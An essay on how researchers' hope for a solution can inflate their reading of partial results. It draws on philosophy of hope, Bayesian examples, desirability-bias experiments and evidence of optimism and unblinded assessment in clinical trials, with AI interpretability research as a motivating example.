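# How wanting a solution distorts the assessment of research progress

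## Hope, belief and partial results

Researchers who work on an unsolved problem usually hope to solve it, in that they want a solution and think one is possible, though many would not call it likely. Their evidence so far consists of partial results, which are findings that bear on the problem without solving it, such as the finding that a drug not yet given to patients shrinks tumours in mice. Someone has to judge how much each result shows, and the people who know the work best are often those who most want it to succeed. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion people want affects how they gather or weigh evidence, and desirability bias when people expect an outcome more because they want it. Either could make a researcher more confident in a partial result than the evidence warrants.

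Medicine has a long record of such results, and research on artificial intelligence has a shorter one, much of it from three overlapping fields. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Interpretability is the attempt to explain the behaviour of a model (a trained AI system, usually a neural network) from its internal workings. Scalable oversight is the search for ways that weaker judges, human or machine, could supervise more capable systems. All three have central problems that remain open and that some people badly want solved.

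### Hoping, pursuing and believing

Philosophers have a standard account of hope, which combines a desire with a belief about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes J. P. Day's version of 1969, on which a person hopes for something if she wishes for it and thinks it has some degree of probability, "however small". R. S. Downie's version of 1963 leaves out whatever is certain or merely logically possible, and keeps the improbable. Nearly all versions agree that hope needs no minimum probability. Optimism is different, since an optimist also thinks the outcome more likely than not. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. (Psychologists often build a fair chance of success into their definition of hope, so their findings about "hope" do not always concern the same attitude.)

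Andrew Chignell describes a near-consensus among philosophers that the standard account, which defines hope as desire plus belief in possibility, is inadequate. One objection is that two people can want the same outcome equally and agree about its chances, yet one hopes while the other despairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chignell suggests that the hopeful person focuses on the outcome as possible, while the despairing person focuses on it as improbable. Philip Pettit has proposed that the more substantial kind of hope consists in acting as if the outcome had a good chance. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people typically don't do this, but consider the chances, as they are, good enough to try.

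The simple account is enough for judging research, because it shows that a person can hope for a result with only a tiny credence, or assigned probability, that it will happen. The proposed additions are still relevant, because if hoping means dwelling on the ways an idea could succeed, or acting as if it probably will, it could plausibly raise the person's credence too. That is a guess about psychology, however, and the philosophers were offering accounts of what hope is.

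Judging an idea worth pursuing is an attitude between hoping that it works and believing that it does. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit, and *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer 2025) restates the distinction. In the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat "as if it were true", for instance when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer in a trial. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to work on, and they can reasonably choose a theory that is currently less believable than its rivals. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025) uses Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit as formulating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing it. Scientists can do all of this without believing the hypothesis or even thinking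 it probable.

Cabrera points out in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that different rules also apply to believing a theory and pursuing it. People can decide to pursue a theory, but they mostly cannot decide to believe one. It would be irrational to believe ten rival hypotheses at once, but a scientist can sensibly pursue all ten to find out which is true. She can even pursue a theory she knows is inconsistent, hoping to repair it, or an idea still too vague for anyone to believe or disbelieve.

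Cabrera blames much of the quarrel over string theory on a failure to distinguish these attitudes. String theory treats the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and it became prominent in physics without direct experimental support. Some critics attributed this to groupthink, while one prominent defender, Richard Dawid, argued that physicists had begun to assess theories by new, non-empirical methods. Cabrera thinks both sides confused whether to believe the theory with whether to work on it. When Dawid writes that string theorists have a high degree of trust in their theory, he could mean that they believe it or that they think it is worth working on. The word "promising", which is common in research papers, is ambiguous in the same way.

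A current example from AI shows that researchers can hope for a result without pursuing it or having strong evidence for believing it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one researcher's account of the work at ARC, a nonprofit that tries to explain neural networks from the inside. It describes a hoped-for tool that would detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons. The writer finds the hope reasonable when stated in plain English, but says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many at ARC remain optimistic that such a tool is possible, but they have mostly set it aside while they work on a prior question.

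### Why a credence of 5 or 10 per cent can be enough

Suppose a project takes one unit of effort, say a year of a small team's time, and success would be worth 40 units. If the team gives the idea a 5 per cent chance of working, the expected return is 0.05 × 40, or 2 units, which is twice the effort. At 10 per cent the return is 4 units, and at 2.5 per cent it just equals the effort. A team with no better use for its year should go ahead at 5 or 10 per cent, and nobody on it needs to think that the idea will probably work.

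Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, reasons in this way in *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post explaining why he went back to lead the organisation. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. The plan requires that good explanations of neural networks exist, which he thinks very likely, and that finding them is tractable, to which he gives less than even odds. He argues that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that the next few years of work would lower that risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months, which would limit the loss if he is wrong. The post also uses the phrase "excited about our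 chances", which is compatible with a credence of 10 per cent when the stakes are high enough.

Some funders have adopted the same reasoning as policy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still expects some grants to achieve nothing and a few successes to produce a disproportionate share of the good it does.

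Failed projects can also have some value. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted, at the Large Hadron Collider. Either finding it or ruling it out would have taught physicists a great deal, so the search was worthwhile either way.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on numbers nobody can measure well. In the example above, if the true credence were 1 per cent, the expected return would be 0.4 units and the project would not be worth a year. People are not good at telling 1 per cent from 5, and someone who wants the project to go ahead can inflate the payoff as easily as the probability. Still, the argument shows that a researcher can justify the work without a high credence, and she should raise her credence only in response to evidence.

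### Where hope could get into the calculation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should raise or lower a credence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a result if the idea works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the idea does not. Suppose a researcher gives a new method a 10 per cent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. The method then passes a test that working methods pass 60 per cent of the time and useless ones 20 per cent. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and her estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If she treats the ratio as 9, the odds become 9 to 9 and her estimate rises to 50 per cent. She only has to assume that useless methods pass about 7 per cent of the time, rather than 20, to make this mistake. A ratio of 3 is not unusually low. On reasonable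 assumptions, a finding that just reaches the customary threshold of statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05, has a ratio of only about 2.5 to 3.4.

Small exaggerations do more damage when they accumulate. Three independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 3.4, which raises a credence of 10 per cent to about 27 per cent. If a researcher reads each ratio as 3, they multiply to 27 and raise the same credence to 75 per cent. She makes only a modest error at each step, finding a slightly encouraging result fairly encouraging.

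Hope could influence this calculation at several points. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) allows that motives may affect any stage of testing a hypothesis. But she argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and partial results are well suited to providing one.

Hope can first distort an assessment through the prior, the credence a person holds before the result comes in. If a researcher starts at 20 per cent when what she knows supports only 10, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 will move her to 43 per cent instead of 25. Enough further evidence would correct this, provided she reads it accurately.

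Hope could also distort the weight she gives to the result, as when she reads a 3 as a 9. Because she wants the method to work, she may dwell on how it might have produced the result and spend little time imagining how the result might have arisen without it.

Hope could also affect which results she checks. Suppose that in one run in five a fault in the code reverses the test result. If she checks every run and repairs the faults, a pass keeps its ratio of 3. If she looks for faults only when the result disappoints her, she corrects the false failures but misses the false passes. Useless methods then pass 36 per cent of the time and working ones 68 per cent, so the ratio for a pass falls to about 1.9, even though every correction she made was valid.

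The last distortion comes from deciding when to stop testing. Suppose she repeats the original test on fresh data until the method passes, up to five times, and reports only the pass. A working method will pass at least once 99 per cent of the time and a useless one 67 per cent, so the ratio is about 1.5. If she still treats the pass as having a ratio of 3, and does the same in two more experiments, she will reach the 75 per cent credence above when her evidence supports only about 27 per cent. The error comes from leaving out the failures. If she had counted four failures along with one pass, her credence would have fallen from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

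These figures are invented and illustrate only how far ordinary lapses could inflate a person's credence. They are not evidence that hope causes the lapses, since haste, or ignorance of how often useless methods pass, would produce the same numbers. An inflated credence is therefore not in itself a sign of wishful thinking.

### Continuing with a method and relying on it

The harm from the inflated credence depends on what someone uses it for. The project that costs one unit and would be worth 40 if it succeeded has an expected return of about 11 units at 27 per cent and 30 units at 75 per cent. The researcher should carry on in both cases, as she should have at 5 per cent, so her mistake has changed how she feels about her work but not what she should do next. Carrying on will also give her more evidence, which may bring the credence back down.

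The mistake can still do harm here. Duerr and Fischer distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is more worth pursuing than another. If a rival project has the same cost and payoff and a 40 per cent chance of success, a team that puts its own chance at 75 per cent when it is really 27 will choose the worse project.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to rely on the method, for example by prescribing the drug or by releasing an AI system because the method indicates that it is safe. If relying on the method gains one unit when it works and loses two when it doesn't, the expected gain is positive only at a credence above two thirds. Someone whose credence is 75 per cent would expect to gain a quarter of a unit, but at the 27 per cent that the evidence supports, the expected loss is about 1.2 units. The required credence rises with the size of the loss relative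 to the gain, and reaches 99 per cent when the loss is 99 times the gain. People who rely on the method can also stop testing it or drop other safeguards, which makes them less likely to discover the error.

In practice, the decision to keep studying a method is hard to separate from the decision to use it, because both rely on the same published claim. A researcher may write that a method is promising and mean that she intends to spend another year on it. A hospital, company or regulator may read the same sentence as a reason to use the method now.

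### Overreading, and the comparisons that guard against it

To overread a result is to draw a stronger conclusion from it than the study's design could support when it was published. Later findings don't change whether a result was overread. A large and careful trial can favour a useless drug by chance, and researchers who report that trial accurately, with its margin of error, have not overread it, even if the drug later fails. Someone who announces a cure after treating six patients, with no untreated patients for comparison, has overread the result even if the drug turns out to work. A later failure is a good reason to re-examine the original study, but the result was overread only if the study's design didn't support the claim as the researchers worded it, since a hedged claim needs less support than a bold one.

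A hypothetical program predicts from hospital records which patients will need intensive care within a day, and it is right 85 per cent of the time.

A baseline is a simpler method that a new method must beat for the new method's result to count in its favour. If a nurse's rule of thumb about pulse and breathing is right 84 per cent of the time, a program that is only slightly more accurate has added very little.

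A control is a comparison condition in which the supposed cause of an effect has been removed. The program's makers may believe that it works by following trends in a patient's readings. To test this, they can shuffle each patient's readings into random order, which destroys the trends, and run everything again. If the program is still right 85 per cent of the time, it was not relying on trends, and their explanation is wrong even though their measurement was accurate.

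A held-out test uses data that played no part in developing or selecting the method. If the developers tried forty versions and kept the one that did best on one set of records, some of its 85 per cent score is due to luck with those records, and testing it on new patients will show how much.

All of these concern the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a good-looking result would have turned up anyway. The researcher in the earlier example put this probability at 7 per cent when it was 20. A study without the relevant comparison can still contain a sound measurement, but its readers have to guess the probability, and hope can distort a guess more easily than it can distort a measurement.

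To tell whether someone has overread a result, one needs to know what the researchers hoped for, because that determines which way a bias would push. One also needs to know which comparisons they made and what they measured, which is often narrower than what they hoped for. It also matters what was claimed and by whom, because a press release or readers may make bolder claims than a cautious paper does, and its authors are not responsible for all of them. Finally, one needs to know what later tests found, especially whether they included a comparison that the first study could have made but did not.

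## What experiments show about desire and the weighing of evidence

Kunda's view that people need a respectable case for the conclusion they want rests on a theory about memory. She proposed that they search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different ones. They feel objective because they are reasoning from things they know. In experiments by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong, people who had come to think of introversion as an advantage recalled more times they had been introverted, and recalled them faster, than people who had come to think this of extraversion. Their actual characters limited the effect. When extraversion seemed useful, extraverts and introverts both rated themselves as more extraverted, but the extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts.

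Psychologists had long argued over whether they needed motives to explain such findings. Critics in the 1970s mainly argued that people might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. For example, a student who usually does well has some reason to blame a bad mark on the exam. Critics could reinterpret any experiment of the time in this way, and some theorists doubted that experiments would ever settle the matter.

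The criticism is stronger than it may look, because prior beliefs should affect how people judge a study. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that home care is better for young children than day care. She thinks that half the studies are good ones, which reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the rest are right 50 per cent of the time. She should then think a study 62 per cent likely to be good if it favours home care, but only 26 per cent likely if it favours day care. She would be right to look harder for faults in a study that favours day care, even if she did not want either kind of care to turn out better.

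Researchers can separate the two explanations by finding people who believe one thing and wish that the opposite were true.

### Would-be parents who hoped they were wrong

For *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better than day care. Half of them nevertheless intended to use day care, so these 18 "conflicted" participants had a reason to hope that their belief was mistaken. The other 18 planned to use only home care, so their belief and their wishes agreed. The two groups began with almost the same opinion. On a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior), the conflicted group averaged 7.72 and the unconflicted group 7.89.

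All participants read about two invented studies that disagreed. In one, researchers randomly assigned children to day care or home care. In the other, researchers compared groups of children matched statistically on several relevant variables. Half the participants read that the randomised study favoured day care and the matched study favoured home care, and the other half read the reverse. Because of this swap, a general preference for one method could not explain why participants trusted whichever study gave a particular answer.

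Participants then said which method was more valid, listed the strengths and weaknesses of each, and rated how convincing each study was. The experimenters combined these answers into one score, with higher numbers favouring the matched study. The conflicted group's average score was 0.55 when the matched study supported day care and −0.14 when it supported home care. They rated the same method more highly when it produced the result they hoped for, even though that result contradicted what they believed. The unconflicted group's score was higher when the matched study supported home care (0.02) than when it supported day care (−0.43), but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

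After reading one study on each side, the conflicted group's average belief that home care was better fell from 7.72 to 4.89, just below the midpoint of the scale, so they no longer favored home care. The unconflicted group's average fell only to 7.17. Both groups had started out equally convinced that day care was worse, so if prior belief had governed how they read the studies, both should have been harder on the evidence for day care.

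With 18 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experimenters also selected people who were already conflicted instead of assigning people to be conflicted at random, and a strong belief in home care is probably unusual among people who plan to use day care. Some of them may have overstated that belief on the first questionnaire and would have given a lower figure the second time whatever they read. This could explain part of the fall to 4.89. It explains the ratings of the studies less well, because even people who believed only weakly in home care had no reason, apart from their wishes, to prefer the study that contradicted that belief. The experiment is good evidence that desire can matter when it conflicts with belief, but it needs larger replications before anyone relies on the numbers.

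Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, found that the moral offensiveness of a scientific hypothesis biased people's judgement of it as an explanation, even after the researchers allowed for how credible people had thought it beforehand. Offering money for accuracy did not remove the bias. Finding a hypothesis offensive differs from hoping for a result, but both give people a reason, unrelated to the evidence, to care about the answer.

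### Predictions and probabilities

The would-be parents were judging evidence about an existing situation, and nobody was going to show them the right answer. People making forecasts may soon be proved wrong, and those who know this have a reason to restrain their hopes. Psychologists have therefore studied desirability bias in forecasts as a special case of motivated reasoning.

Supporters of a candidate or a team usually expect it to win. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. But these figures do not show that wanting a result made people expect it, because people may also come to support whoever looks likely to win, or hear mostly good things about the candidate they prefer. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl,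 therefore included only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it. Only 17 reports met these criteria.

Most of the experiments were games of chance. Typically, a participant learns what proportion of the cards in a pack carry a mark and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose her money or points. She then predicts whether she will draw a marked card. Across 12 samples, the odds that participants would predict a marked card were 2.26 times as high when they wanted one. Someone who predicts an unwanted card half the time would therefore predict a wanted card 69 per cent of the time.

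When experimenters instead asked how likely a marked card was, or how confident participants felt, desire had no overall effect. The average difference across nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations. An obvious explanation is that people who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50 per cent" whatever they want the card to be. When they have to name the card, an even split gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so their wishes can influence the choice.

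Outside games of chance, wanting an outcome did raise the stated probability, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations in five experiments, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The results varied widely. One of these experiments, by Klein in 1999, is especially relevant to partial results. Participants would win $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. Some gave the probability of a win before hearing anything about the contest, and their wishes made no difference. Others first learned that the competitor they were judging had won the opening round. In that group, people who wanted the competitor to win gave higher probabilities, so they seem to have given more weight to the same early result.

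At least one positive finding about stated probabilities has failed to replicate. Vosgerau reported in 2010 that people can mistake arousal from another source for a feeling about an outcome, which makes them more optimistic or pessimistic about its chances. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, a failed one by de Molière and Harris in 2016.

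### Guessing in the hoped-for direction

To explain this uneven record, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed in *The desirability bias in predictions* that people often assess the evidence realistically, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, they guess in favor of the outcome they want. On this "biased-guessing" account, desire affects people's predictions without changing their view of the evidence.

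To test this, they first ran a stricter version of the card game, in which the experimenter did not know which cards a participant wanted and so could not hint at an answer. Each correct prediction earned 25 cents. The 15 students predicted a given card 69 per cent of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50 per cent when it was worth nothing and 38 per cent when it would cost them a dollar. The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and again made some answers worth a dollar. The bias nearly vanished, with corresponding figures of 58, 54 and 52 per cent. Participants usually had at least a faint idea of the right answer and based their predictions on that.

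In a further experiment, the researchers added questions that almost nobody could answer, such as whether Paris established its police force in 1676 or 1667. The bias returned on these questions, at 48, 42 and 31 per cent. This fits the biased-guessing account, although the difference in bias between the new and old questions was not statistically significant.

Someone testing a new method usually lacks relevant facts and gets results that vary by chance. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Windschitl, Miller and colleagues studied forecasts that involved both kinds of uncertainty, about facts (epistemic) and about chance (aleatory). In their first experiment, 53 students each joined a team, handled pairs of toy cars, and predicted which car in each pair would win a race, for 24 races. Every win for their own team earned points towards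 a snack.

When the cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a win for the yellow car 75 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for students on the blue team. The figures were 10 and 2 per cent when the blue car looked faster, and 85 and 83 per cent when the yellow car looked faster. Desire affected predictions most when the evidence was balanced, and students rarely predicted a win for their own team's car when it was obviously slower.

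The researchers had also expected more bias on courses full of bumps and obstacles, where a worse car could win by luck and a hopeful prediction would be easier to excuse. The obstacles made almost no difference. Chance slightly increased the bias in a computer game the team added, but its combined effect across all the studies was not significant. Students showed the bias even in races with almost no luck involved, so they did not need randomness as an excuse. The biased-guessing account may still explain the card results, but these experiments suggest that people can also lean towards what they want when they have real evidence to interpret.

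Later studies, including *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, have also found that desire affects predictions more than likelihood judgements. A researcher who says that a method will work on larger systems is making a prediction. If she instead gives it a 30 per cent chance, she is making a likelihood judgement, which desire has affected less in experiments. But she can't work out the right number from a pack of cards, so desire may affect her estimate more than the average of 0.01 suggests.

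### When the outcome is something to fear

Most of these experiments offered people something to gain. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) instead reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants in all, on what people do when one of the possibilities is unpleasant. In the first, 60 people saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later, and on others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on whether the shock came, and they could earn money for accuracy, so they had a reason to report what they saw.

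Participants recognised the threatening pattern less often than the harmless one. The next three experiments used the threat of losing money, and two of them used different visual tasks. The gap in accuracy ranged from 4 to 17 percentage points. Across all participants in the four experiments, accuracy averaged 78 per cent for harmless patterns and 70 per cent for threatening ones.

Ambiguity widened the gap in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patterns that were easy or moderately hard to identify and about 8 points for the hardest. The bias also differed from person to person. Participants who showed a strong bias in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half too, and some consistently leaned towards the threatening answer.

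In the third experiment, the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 5 pence to £10. Participants took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. Wanting to be right could not help them much because the patterns had already disappeared from the screen.

In the fourth experiment, participants could put the effort to use. They had up to 40 seconds to decide whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, which was long enough to count them. People who said they always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced the bias. It had no such effect on the 53 per cent who never counted, and no clear effect on the participants as a whole. Participants chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But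 the result agrees with Kunda's conclusion from earlier research that a desire for accuracy reduces bias only if people have a better method available and know that it is better. In some studies, this desire helped only when the experimenters introduced it before people saw the evidence.

The last experiment compared losses with gains. Half of the 600 participants began with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other half gained 50 pence whenever one appeared, so both groups could expect to finish with about £8. The group facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points, while the group hoping for gains showed none and was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some of these participants were hedging by answering that they had seen no gain, so that they could still collect the accuracy bonus if the money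 did not come.

The researchers think anxiety probably causes the bias. People reported more anxiety when they faced losses, and those who reported more tended to be more biased, though that correlation was weak. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not clearly increase the bias. Hope for a gain can also distort judgement. The students with the toy cars had only a snack to gain, and their bias was large. But they had joined a team and were not paid to be accurate, and either difference could explain the contrast.

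### From the laboratory to researchers

Some researchers are trying to prevent something they fear. People who expect advanced AI systems to become dangerous, for example, have strong reasons to want a method of controlling those systems to work. If the pattern in these experiments carried over to their research, they would be especially likely to read too much into a result that had several possible explanations. Reminding them how much depends on being right would not help much by itself. Extra effort would help if it made the result less ambiguous, for instance by adding a control or a held-out test.

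All of this is extrapolation, because judging a pattern that appears for 150 milliseconds is very different from judging months of experiments. The participants also could do nothing to avoid the shock, whereas researchers hope their work will avert the danger. Fear could also lead a researcher to prepare herself for failure and undervalue a good result.

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, has run puzzle exercises that are closer to research planning. Capable people in these exercises made confident plans that depended on convenient assumptions. The results are only suggestive, because there was no comparison group of people who did not care about solving the puzzle, and plain overconfidence or inexperience with that kind of puzzle could have produced the same plans. The players' reasoning was also partly reasonable. A puzzle normally has a solution, so if every plan a player can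 think of requires a certain assumption, she has some reason to believe it. People working on an unsolved problem can't count on a solution existing.

The experiments show that wanting something to be true can, by itself, change how people rate a study, what they predict and even what they report seeing. The effect is strongest when the evidence is balanced or unclear. The participants were mostly students and people recruited online, judging unfamiliar material for small rewards, so the experiments do not show how large the effect would be among researchers. That would require studying working scientists directly. Training and critical colleagues might reduce the bias in a laboratory or research institute. But on Kunda's theory, expertise could also make it worse, because an expert can construct a respectable case for more conclusions.

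Researchers also differ from most of these participants because they have some control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases from their review because desire can then be a legitimate reason for optimism. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so has a better chance of winning. Similarly, a researcher determined to solve a problem can reasonably give herself a somewhat higher chance of success than she would give someone less committed. But her determination does not affect how strong the evidence from a finished experiment is.

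## Researchers who hope for a result in medicine and social science

Clinical trials offer a fairly direct way to check working scientists' judgment, because investigators often state what they expect and the trial then shows whether they were right. Some trials also show how a doctor's ratings change when she knows which patients received the treatment. Social scientists have given many teams the same data to analyze and compared the teams' answers with the members' politics. Most of these people were doing their ordinary work, unlike the volunteers in laboratory experiments on desire. But researchers who want a treatment to work usually also expect it to. They may profit if it does, and they probably chose to study it because it looked better than the alternatives. Any of these could lead to optimistic errors even if hope had no effect.

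### What investigators expect from their own trials

Before a large trial begins, the investigators have to assume how large the treatment's effect will be, because the number of patients they need depends on it. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2010) compared these assumptions with the results of 359 trials run by the US National Cancer Institute's cooperative groups. Only 17 per cent of the trials found the effect the investigators had expected.

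Cancer trials often report a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death or relapse in treated patients with the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means the rate is 30 per cent lower with the treatment. In trials with conclusive results, the observed ratio was a median of 1.34 times the ratio investigators had assumed. At that median, a team expecting 0.70 would have found about 0.94, a reduction of only 6 per cent. In inconclusive trials, the median was 1.86 times. The difference between the two medians is partly statistical, because a trial planned around a large effect will often be inconclusive if it finds a small one.

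*'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* repeated the analysis for 130 American cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. The corresponding medians had fallen to 1.07 for trials that found a significant benefit and 1.32 for the rest. Even so, fewer than 10 per cent of the trials found an effect as large as the one projected, and almost two thirds included no rationale for the projection.

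The effect sizes assumed in planning a trial may not be what the investigators believed. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 250 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.70, and about 1,200 to have the same chance of detecting 0.85. Investigators who know that they cannot recruit enough patients for the larger trial may assume the larger effect to make a smaller trial look adequate, as Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. Effects also tend to shrink in large trials because of selection, whatever anyone wanted. Treatments usually reach a large trial because they did well in small ones, and some of them did well by luck.

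Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of newly registered trials how likely their trial was to find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. By the time of the analysis, 104 of the trials had reported that outcome. The investigators had given an average probability of 60 per cent, and 43 per cent of those trials found such a benefit. More than a fifth of the investigators had put the chance at 90 per cent or higher. Such confidence is hard to justify, because a trial with the usual 80 per cent power misses a real effect of the assumed size one time in five.

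The investigators did know something. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the successful one had received the higher forecast about three quarters of the time. But the forecasts were too high overall, and by a standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, they were no better than answering 50 per cent every time. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 and lower is better.)

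The investigators were much less accurate about practical matters. On average they gave their trials a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but only 13 per cent did. Only 17 per cent of the investigators who received the survey answered it, nobody paid them for accuracy, and some may have wanted to sound confident. The survey shows that investigators overestimate their own projects, but it can't separate the effect of hope from the selection of optimistic people and projects, or from the ordinary tendency to underestimate how long things take.

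A better test would compare people who have a stake in a trial with people who don't. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, collected neurologists' forecasts for three trials, in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. According to Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, the study did not find that co-investigators were more optimistic than independent experts. The study covered very few trials, and the independent neurologists presumably also wanted better treatments for their patients. Still, it is the most direct comparison here, and it doesn't support the idea that a personal stake inflates forecasts.

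Specialists are not always too optimistic. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, 148 cancer experts made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Their Brier scores were 0.21 with a short training module and 0.22 without it, both better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Their probabilities were also close to the actual frequencies of success.

### Predicting whether a finding will hold up

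Cancer researchers have to decide how far to trust partial results from mice before a drug reaches patients. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts about six mouse experiments that a large replication project was about to repeat. On average, the experts gave a 75 per cent chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50 per cent chance that the effect would be at least as large as the original. Results from five of the repeats were available by the time of the analysis, and none met either criterion.

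If each experiment had a 75 per cent chance of reaching significance, independently of the others, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. The experts were therefore very probably too confident, but five results are too few to estimate by how much. If the true chance were 40 per cent, all five would still fail about 8 per cent of the time.

Experts were more confident about studies close to their own work. For those studies, 63 per cent of their forecasts gave a probability of at least 75 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for other studies. Someone whose research builds on a finding has a reason to want it to be true. She may also have built on it because she already found it convincing, or she may know so much about the experiment that she forgets how often similar ones fail. The experts were not asked what they wanted, so their forecasts are consistent with any of these explanations.

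The experts may also have judged the original findings well but underestimated how hard it is to repeat them, which would be a different mistake from overreading the original results. Critics questioned how faithfully the project had followed the original methods, and two of its repeats were judged uninterpretable. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. In two of the repeats that missed significance, the new and original data combined still suggested some effect.

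### Assessors who know which patients were treated

Someone also has to judge how the patients in a trial are doing. Recording a death requires little judgment, but an assessor rating pain or wound healing could easily lean towards the result she wants. Many trials therefore use blinded assessors, who do not know which treatment each patient received.

Some trials have had both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same outcome. In 2012, Hróbjartsson, Tendal and colleagues combined such trials for outcomes with two possible values, such as improved or not improved. They divided each treatment's odds ratio from the unblinded ratings by its odds ratio from the blinded ones, so a figure below 1 meant that the unblinded assessors saw more benefit. The average was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If a treatment did nothing and half the patients in each group remained ill,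 an unblinded assessor with a bias of that size would report that only 39 per cent of the treated patients were still ill.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues later found the same pattern for other subjective outcomes. In a 2013 analysis of rating scales, unblinded assessors rated the benefit 0.23 standard deviations higher than blinded assessors did. For the time until an event such as a relapse, hazard ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.73 times those from blinded assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reviews all three figures and found moderate inconsistency among the underlying trials, so the averages do not describe every trial.

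Both assessors judge the same patients, so the choice of a promising project cannot explain the difference between their ratings. But an unblinded assessor may want the treatment to work, expect it to work, or have money at stake, and blinding removes all three influences at once. These trials show how knowing which treatment each patient received affects the ratings, but not how much of that effect comes from hope.

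The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict them, because it found that blinding made no difference on average to estimated treatment effects. But it compared different trials of similar treatments, some blinded and some not, and these can also differ in their patients, doses and general quality. Any of these differences could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. For example, if unblinded trials tended to enrol patients who were harder to treat, a generous assessor might only raise their results to the level of the blinded trials.

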